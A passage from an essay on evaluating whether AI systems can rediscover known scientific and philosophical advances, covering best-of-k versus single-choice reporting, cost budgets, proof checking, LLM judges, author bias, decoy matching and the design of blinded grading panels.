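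One of their results understates GPT-5's performance. They report that it ranked the real hypothesis above an alternative in 37.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But whenever GPT-5 left the real hypothesis out of its top five, they counted it as last of all 16. Treating the 11 unlisted hypotheses as tied raises the figure to about 57%, a little better than chance.

### Choosing among a system's own ideas

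Other results suggest that models can select fairly well. In a tournament run by Chen and colleagues, four models chose five of their twenty hypotheses, and the chosen hypotheses matched at more than double the best single model's rate. The larger number of candidates can't directly explain this, because five hypotheses drawn at random from the twenty would match, on average, at the same rate as all twenty. Unless the models wrote better hypotheses for the tournament than they did alone, the gain came from their reviews and choices.

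*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a pre-registered study in machine learning, compares a selection rule with random choice from the same pools of hypotheses. The rule kept hypotheses that the generating model rated as likely but predicted other models would rate as less likely. On a measure of how far the truth of the hypotheses exceeded an LLM panel's expectations, the rule scored 2.87 and random choice scored 1.32.

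Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, go further and argue that models are held back by generation, not judgement. They turned 200 recent machine learning papers into a game of Twenty Questions. A model sees the research problem and asks up to 100 yes-or-no questions of a second model that has read the paper. LLM judges then score its best guess at the paper's idea from 1 to 10. In one experiment, several candidate questions were available at each turn, and a model chose which to ask. These are the scores after 30 questions:

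| Who proposed the questions | Who chose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, one per turn | No choice | 4.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, four per turn | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.57 |
| Four models, one each | Random choice | 4.43 |
| Four models, one each | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.20 |
| Four models, one each | GPT-5.4 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.4, one per turn | No choice | 5.78 |

The weaker model gained much more from choosing among other models' questions than among four of its own, and it chose as well as GPT-5.4 did. Gao and colleagues conclude that it judged questions well enough but lacked good ones to choose from.

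The last row weakens this conclusion. GPT-5.4 was one of the four proposers, and always choosing GPT-5.4's question would have scored about 5.78. None of the four models, including GPT-5.4, scored that high as chooser. Their choices were better than random, but they still lost about 0.6 points by passing over good questions.

The game also gives more help than a rediscovery test should. Every answer comes from a model that has read the paper, so a bad choice soon gets a "no". A system that has to select a finished theory gets no such feedback.

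A separate part of the study shows that listing the right idea can mean little. Before the game, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B each listed 30 possible solutions for 100 of the papers. On the 24 papers where both lists contained the core idea, GPT-OSS-120B still finished 2.28 points behind GPT-5.4, compared with 2.54 points on all 100.

Apparently nobody has yet reported, for complete research ideas, both how often at least one of k attempts matches the known advance and how often the system's own first choice does. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a suitable design for a different task, finding laws in data. A model generates 20 candidates for each task and narrows them down to one in two rounds without seeing the test data. The researchers then compare its choice with the best of the 20.

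### Two ways to report the same system

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports the best of three runs on one benchmark and all 50 attempts on the other. The first benchmark has five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules. ARIA adds up the rules found in the best run in each world, without deducting points for wrong ones.

Counting only the best run in each world can produce a total that five single runs, one per world, would not usually reach. Suppose a model is equally likely to find one, two or three of a world's five rules in any run. A single run in each of the five worlds would find 10 of the 25 rules on average, for a score of 0.40. The best of three runs would average 2.67 rules per world, for a score of 0.53.

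The second benchmark asks an agent to design a material from 40 compounds at low experimental cost. ARIA published the whole spread of scores, so readers can see how a typical attempt went. The first convention suits ARIA's question of whether models can find hidden rules at all, while the second convention is more useful to someone who can make only one attempt.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports both kinds of result separately. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Separate reporting would also work for a rediscovery test, although this is not one because no answers were known. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof that passes an automatic check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and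 the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
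| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved the two conjectures in its official score on every attempt, so here the single attempt identified what it could solve reliably, and the extra attempts showed what else it could solve sometimes. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 per solved conjecture in the official run. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, all failed.

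In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that during the official run Astra also disproved conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The disproof is valid, but they left it out of the score because it exceeded Epoch AI's budget. The software had calculated the spending using another model's lower prices, and the true cost was $405.

A budget is a better unit than a number of attempts, because one attempt can contain many tries. An agent given 72 hours can repeatedly abandon one approach and start another. Its result is not comparable to that of a chatbot that answers in a minute, even though both count as one attempt.

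### Checking a proof and checking an argument

Epoch AI could run hundreds of attempts without giving false credit because it used Lean, a proof assistant that can check a proof without a known solution to compare it with. The AI system can use the same checker, discard its failures and submit only the proof that passes as its one chosen answer. The number of failures affects the cost but not whether the proof is correct.

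Some scientific targets allow a similar check. Anyone can test a proposed black-hole symmetry by substituting it into the equation, and Kepler could check his third law against the distances and periods he had. But many checks let some wrong answers through. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and LLM judges have this problem, and that more attempts cannot separate the correct answers from the wrong ones that pass.

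No such checker exists for Gettier's argument. If one of 40 outputs contains the harbour case and its conclusion, a grader can find it by comparing each output with Gettier's paper. A system that has never seen the paper would have to recognise for itself that this answer refutes the accepted definition of knowledge and that the other 39 do not. A good philosopher might recognise this too, since the argument persuaded most of Gettier's readers, but that would take the kind of philosophical judgement the test is meant to measure.

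Lean can confirm that two proofs establish the same theorem, but not that they use the same argument. Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, and they called such comparisons "subtle and subjective". A test requires these comparisons if its target is the argument, as in most of philosophy, but not if its target is the theorem.

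### Should many attempts count?

Research communities also make many attempts. Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation each published part of the idea, and other scientists of the time presumably had ideas that led nowhere. It seems unfair to compare a model's only answer with the best idea of a whole generation. If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, an expert would have to read about 50 answers on average to find a theory that once took decades to develop, which would be well worth the effort.

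However, scientific communities also select among their ideas, without a reference statement to guide them. Kepler, for example, rejected his third law when he first thought of it. A tester who counted every idea he had would have credited him with the discovery then, but few people would say he discovered the law if he had never gone back to it.

Counting every attempt can also reward a system for listing possibilities. A program that prints all 4,950 pairs of 100 variables will include the right pair without having discovered anything. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once systems can generate millions of plausible hypotheses, the problem for science is deciding which deserve scarce resources. It also warns that agreement among several models doesn't show that an idea is sound, because the models may share training data and weaknesses.

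Allowing many attempts is therefore a fair way to test whether a system can generate an idea. Showing that it can rediscover one also requires that the answer be selected without access to the known advance. The system itself or a group of other models could make the selection, within a budget the tester fixes in advance. If people make the selection, they share credit for the result.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) offers a way to penalize long lists. A system may submit several ideas with probabilities that add up to 1, and its penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave the right idea. The penalty is 3 bits if the right idea is one of eight equally weighted ideas, and 6.6 bits if it is one of 100. If the system gave the right idea a probability of 90%, the penalty is only 0.15 bits, so a system scores better if it can identify its best idea.

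The same researchers used this way of counting bits to estimate how many attempts a system might need. A model tried to reach the core idea of a recent paper by asking multiple-choice questions and giving each possible answer a probability. A guide that knew the paper picked the answers, and each pick added log₂(1/p) bits to a total, where p was the probability the model had given that answer. If the total is K bits, the model's chance of reaching the idea without a guide is at least 2⁻ᴷ, because it could have picked the same answers by luck.

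The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits over 87 papers. This means that the chance of success per unguided attempt is at least about one in 10²¹. If the true chance were that low, no practical number of attempts would be enough. It may be much higher, because the calculation follows one route to the idea and there may be many others.

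## Blinded experts and panels

Someone has to check any grading method by reading some of the outputs and deciding which contain the advance. Experts in the subject are the natural choice, but they usually know the answer. Hiding which system wrote an output prevents favouritism but not hindsight bias.

### Station's 33 components

In October 2026, Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung published *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, one of the more careful rediscovery tests so far. They tested Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. The agents ran on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had no internet access. At the end of each run, another agent combined their findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

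The targets were three papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. The agents received each paper's research question and the materials for experiments, such as a trained model, but not the results. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the papers' main findings into 11, 12 and 10 components.

One of the papers studies a program that learned by trial and error to solve a box-pushing puzzle. One component of its finding is that a simple classifier can predict the program's future moves from its internal state. Another is that changing this state changes the plan. A third is that the program plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations.

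A GPT-5.5 judge scored every component 0 or 1, following a fixed procedure:

1. It read the source paper and noted what each component required, including similar ideas that should not count.
2. It read the report and copied the strongest quotation for each component, or recorded that there was none.
3. Only then did it give scores. A 1 required the same claim, evidence for that particular claim, and no contradiction elsewhere in the report.

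Asking for the quotation first makes it harder for a judge to fill gaps, because the judge has to point to actual words. The components also allow for reformulations. For example, descriptions other than "spiral sink" can satisfy the component about the path that a network's internal states follow over time.

The table gives the percentage of components recovered, averaged over three runs. The other systems were Codex Multiagent-v2 and three versions of AI Scientist-v2. The last column shows the best score among them for each group.

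| Source paper | Group of components | Station | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving program | Reading plans from the internal state | 99.1 | 52.8 |
| | How the plans develop | 63.9 | 8.3 |
| | Changing the plans | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Low-rank structure in language models' outputs | The structure exists | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| | The same relations hold for different continuations | 92.6 | 13.9 |
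| | The relations can predict outputs | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| Memory in recurrent neural networks | Gradual forgetting in linear networks | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| | Abrupt forgetting in nonlinear networks | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| | Trade-offs when capacity is limited | 53.7 | 0.0 |

Station's totals for the three papers were 75.8%, 70.4% and 41.9%, an average of 62.7%. The other systems averaged between 14.4% and 20.6%, although they had at least as much time for experiments.

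The wording of the questions probably explains some of the high scores. Du and Chung asked whether language models' outputs have "low-rank structure", meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation. Every system recovered at least 86% of the components stating that this structure exists, so those components mainly test whether a system can confirm a suggestion. The question also mentions prediction, but Station recovered only 18.5% of the components about it. Naming a finding in the question doesn't help much if the system still has to produce difficult evidence for it.

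The percentages also give every component equal weight. The discovery that the puzzle-solving program plans in both directions, which Station's agents failed to recover, counts as much as the type of classifier used to read the program's state. No run averaged above 83.3%, so complete rediscoveries were rare or absent.

Du and Chung acknowledge that the models may have seen the planning paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of the models have later training cutoffs. They argue that the other systems recovered little of it and that a remembered finding would not count without experimental evidence. But a model that remembered the finding would also know which experiment to run. The other systems' poor results are the better argument, because those systems used some of the same models.

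The instructions for the final reports also differed. Station's writer was told to present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging", while Codex was told to state its claims narrowly and include failed approaches. A judge looking for clear statements might therefore favour Station's reports, though this difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

### One author and six reports

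To check the automated judge, Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to score six randomly chosen reports: two from Station, two from Codex and two from AI Scientist-v2. The author knew neither the automated scores nor which system had written each report. The author scored 11 components in each report, and 64 of the 66 judgements (97%) matched the majority of three automated evaluations.

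Two graders who often answer "no" will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study does not give the scores for the six reports, so kappa can only be estimated from the average recovery rates on this task, which were 75.8% for Station, 6.1% for Codex and about 14.5% for AI Scientist-v2. If two of the six reports came from each system, about 32% of the components would be present. Two graders who each said "yes" to a random 32% would agree 0.32² + 0.68² = 56% of the time. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

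That estimate may be slightly too high, because a grader could often agree just by noticing that some reports were much better than others. Calculating chance agreement separately for each kind of system raises it to about 76% and lowers the estimated kappa to 0.88, which is still high.

However, the sample is small and covers only one of the three papers. The study doesn't report the direction of the two disagreements. If about 45 of the 66 components were absent and the judge wrongly accepted two of them, its false-credit rate was about 4%, but with sampling error alone the true rate could be as high as 15%. The judge could also do worse on the other papers, because some components about memory can be satisfied by "equivalent mechanisms", which leaves more room for interpretation than asking whether a report describes a particular experiment.

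More importantly, the author was blinded to source but still knew the answer, having helped to write the planning paper. The judge knew it too, having just read the paper. If both mistook a vague sentence about planning for a description of planning in two directions, they would agree and both be wrong. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applied the rubric much as an author would, but not that someone who didn't know the answer would find the same claims in the reports.

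We also can't tell how independent the author who scored the reports was. The study does not name this person, and Stephen Chung is listed as an author on both the Station study and the planning paper. The format of the reports might also have revealed which system wrote them, since Codex had to link its conclusions to files in its workspace and Station's writer had to remove internal references.

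Du and Chung tried two further questions without choosing a target paper. They picked out interesting findings from the agents' work and compared them with related research. One question was about subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, through training data that seem unrelated to it. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the part of the student model being trained was neither very small nor very large. A paper by other researchers, released after the agents' training cutoffs, reported the same pattern.

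The late release makes leakage unlikely, and the pattern is specific enough to be impressive. But Merton warned about searching many findings for one that resembles a published result, and this comparison had neither a fixed rubric nor a blinded grader. Du and Chung also cite later work in which the pattern disappeared with properly tuned training and enough data, so the agents may have matched a published finding that holds only under particular conditions.

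### What authors know and what they may prefer

Authors are appealing as graders because they know details the paper leaves out. They can tell whether an unfamiliar method is equivalent to their own, and they may have tried the alternatives. But they have a stake in the result. They might enjoy seeing a system confirm their idea, or be reluctant to accept that it took a program one day to find what took them three years.

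*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how authors judge related ideas. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each preprint's background, question and its authors' hypotheses. In their example, the question is why borrowers who are liable for one another's loans repay more reliably than individual borrowers, and the hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another.

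Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the background and question alone. The researchers discarded any background or question containing a sentence too close to the authors' hypotheses. They invited 112,101 scientists to rate five of the models' ideas each, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Of these, 5,259 gave usable ratings, covering 25,139 ideas in total. They rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. Participants and non-respondents were similar in age, citations, publications and earlier use of AI. They could still have differed in their attitude to AI, which the researchers did not measure among non-respondents.

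These authors were not blinded in either way. They reviewed their own hypotheses shortly before the ratings and were told in the survey that AI had generated the ideas.

Authors tended to prefer ideas like their own. The researchers measured how similar each idea was to the author's hypotheses, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. A 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a rise of about 0.34 points in the idea's rated likelihood of being true, on a scale from 1 to 9. Rated feasibility rose by 0.23 points and rated novelty fell by 0.32. Authors were also more willing to pursue similar ideas than these ratings would predict.

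Some of this is reasonable. If an author has already tested a hypothesis and found support for it, a similar one is probably more likely to be true. The author may also have the equipment to pursue it. The study shows a preference for familiar ideas, but not that the preference is a mistake. Authors also were not asked whether an idea was the same as theirs, so the study doesn't measure how often they would give false credit in a rediscovery test.

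The same uncertainty applies to another part of the Station study, in which one of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, and commented that they focused too much on minor details. The proposals may well have had little value, or the author may have undervalued approaches unlike the paper's. Ratings from a specialist who had not worked on the paper would help distinguish these explanations.

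Bao and colleagues also compared the authors' ratings with those of three language models from 2025, which used the same scale. No model's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any quality. The models gave mostly middling scores, even when the researchers encouraged them to use the extremes.

It is hard to tell how serious this apparent failure is, because nobody knows how well a second expert would have done. Each author rated ideas based on their own paper, so no two experts rated the same ideas. For comparison, the researchers used 26,731 conference submissions and found that two peer reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time. When the three models compared two ideas directly, they agreed with the author in 53% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the quality being judged. The best model therefore came close to the reviewers' figure, but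 its task was different, and all three models' answers changed with the order and wording of the question.

The contrast with the 97% agreement in the Station study probably has more to do with the task than with the models. Whether an idea is promising depends partly on taste, and the experts in Mishra and colleagues' study often disagreed about it too. Whether a report states a particular claim and gives evidence for it is a narrower question. Experts grading a rediscovery should therefore answer that question for each component and give any opinion about the quality of the idea separately.

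### Decoys and the remote-viewing experiments

Experts can judge a match without knowing which advance is the target. The tester gives them an output and several candidate advances, and asks which one the output expresses. If the output contains nothing that distinguishes the target from the others, the experts should do no better than chance.

Parapsychologists used this method to test remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place by thought alone. *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* (1976), by Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, reported more than fifty experiments. Typically, one person travelled to a site while another stayed in the laboratory and described whatever came to mind. A description of water and a tall structure fits many places, so anyone who compares it only with the correct site is likely to be impressed. Puthoff and Targ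 therefore asked judges to match a set of descriptions to a set of sites. The judges matched them correctly far more often than chance would predict.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, repeated the experiments and could not confirm the claims. They also examined some of the original transcripts and found cues that had nothing to do with the sites. Some transcripts had dates, and in one the speakers mentioned the previous day's two targets. The judge had a list of the sites in the order they were visited, so these cues could show which transcript belonged to which site. Marks matched transcripts correctly from the cues alone, without visiting any of the sites.

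Defenders of the experiments replied in 1980 that a new judge still beat chance after an editor had removed the cues. Marks and another colleague later obtained the edited transcripts and found that some cues remained. The matching procedure was sound in principle, but its results could reflect anything in the transcripts that helped identify a site, including the dates.

AI outputs can contain similar cues, such as file names, dates or a reference to an earlier prompt. The most important cue is the question the output answers. An expert will match an answer about electrons leaving a metal to Einstein's theory of light, not to natural selection, even if everything in the answer is wrong. All the candidates should therefore be possible answers to the same question.

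Philosophy lends itself to this because many questions have several well-known answers. For Gettier's argument, the five candidates could be:

- True, well-supported belief is not sufficient for knowledge.
- A person can know something without believing it.
- Nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind.
- Evidence must rest on earlier knowledge, so it cannot be used to define knowledge.
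- A person knows only what they could not be wrong about.

A philosopher would recognise all five, but nothing in the list shows which one is the target. Hiding the target is harder with famous scientific advances, because an expert can guess that it is the true theory.

An expert who chooses at random among five statements is right 1/5, or 20%, of the time. For n outputs that experts match independently, the chance of exactly x correct matches is

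P(x) = C(n, x) × 0.2ˣ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ˣ

With 20 outputs, guessing gives four correct matches on average. It gives seven or more about 9% of the time and eight or more about 3% of the time, so a tester using the usual 5% standard would need at least eight. Twelve or more would happen by luck only about once in 10,000 tests. If the expert recognised some outputs and guessed the rest, 12 correct out of 20 would imply that they recognised half, since (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

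This calculation assumes that an expert with no information is equally likely to choose any of the statements. But philosophers might choose Gettier's argument whenever an answer mentions luck. A tester can measure this by mixing in control answers, which address the same question but are known to lack the argument. If experts match 45% of the control answers to Gettier, the baseline is 45% rather than 20%. With 20 control answers, 12 correct matches out of 20 would then be weak evidence, because the 15-point difference between 60% and 45% has a margin of error of about 31 points.

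The experts should also be able to choose "none of these", since otherwise they have to match even a platitude to something. A correct match still doesn't prove a rediscovery. The answer about the cook and the kettle is closer to Gettier's argument than to the other four, but it lacks the conclusion. Matching can show that an output resembles the target more than it resembles the alternatives, but graders still need a rubric to judge whether it is complete.

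Decoys can also go into the rubric. For the planning paper, a tester could add false components to the 11 true ones, such as "the program plans only forwards from the boxes". A specialist who had not read the paper would score all of them without knowing which were false. The share of false components that the specialist accepted would be a direct estimate of the false-credit rate. The tester would need to check that the decoys are false, since an agent might otherwise have good evidence for one.

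### A panel with separate roles

A panel can divide two jobs that one expert can't do properly. The person who writes the prompt has to know the target, or at least avoid giving it away, while the person who summarises an output is more useful without knowing the target.

| Role | What they receive | What the tester hides from them | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writers | The target advance and sources from the period | All outputs | The prompt, the reference statement, the rubric and the decoys, sealed before the test |
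| Summarisers | The outputs | The target and the source of each output | A list of each output's claims, with quotations |
| Matchers | The summaries and quotations, with five candidate statements | Which statement is the target, and the source of each output | One choice for each output, or "none of these" |
| Adjudicators | The full outputs, the reference statement and the rubric | The source of each output and the matchers' choices | A score for every component, with a quotation |

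Experts in the field would have to match and adjudicate. The summarisers need to know enough to follow the outputs, but people from a neighbouring field may be less likely than these experts to guess the target. Using a modern language model to summarise historical advances would be risky, because it could add the famous name for an idea that the output only hints at.

Adjudicators should score the outputs separately before they discuss them. If each of three adjudicators gives false credit 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority would give false credit only 2.8% of the time. If two of them adopt the first one's opinion, the rate stays at 10%, although the result looks unanimous. Knowing the same answer will also make some of their mistakes coincide, so voting would help less than this calculation suggests.

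Experiments on other kinds of judgement support this order. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as the length of a border. When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the groups did not become more accurate. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found something similar among experienced reviewers of American medical grants in 2017. Four panels scored the same applications, and discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels, so one panel's consensus can be a poor guide to what another would decide.

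Discussion helps when one person can show the others that they are wrong. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle, and 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Deciding whether an output mentions inheritance is partly like this, because one adjudicator can point to a sentence that the others missed. But if a vague sentence might imply inheritance, the judgment is more like an estimate, and a confident speaker may persuade the others without being right.

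A sensible compromise is for adjudicators to score independently, discuss only the components they disagree on, and change a score only if someone can quote a passage that justifies the change. The tester would publish the scores from before and after the discussion. If the rediscovery rate rose from 10% to 25% after discussion, readers would want to know which passages led to the changes.

The tester can also check the matchers' and adjudicators' judgements against each other. If adjudicators accept an output that the matchers couldn't connect with the target, either the adjudicators have read too much into it or the summarisers have left something out. The tester can find out which by giving new matchers the full output. If the matchers choose the target but the adjudicators reject the output, it is probably a near-miss.

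No published rediscovery test appears to have used all these roles, and a full panel would be too expensive for thousands of outputs. A tester could use an LLM judge for most outputs and send the panel a random sample of those it accepted and those it rejected. The sample should also include some of the constructed texts used to test LLM judges. If the panel grades those wrongly, the tester should review its other verdicts before using them to correct the judge.
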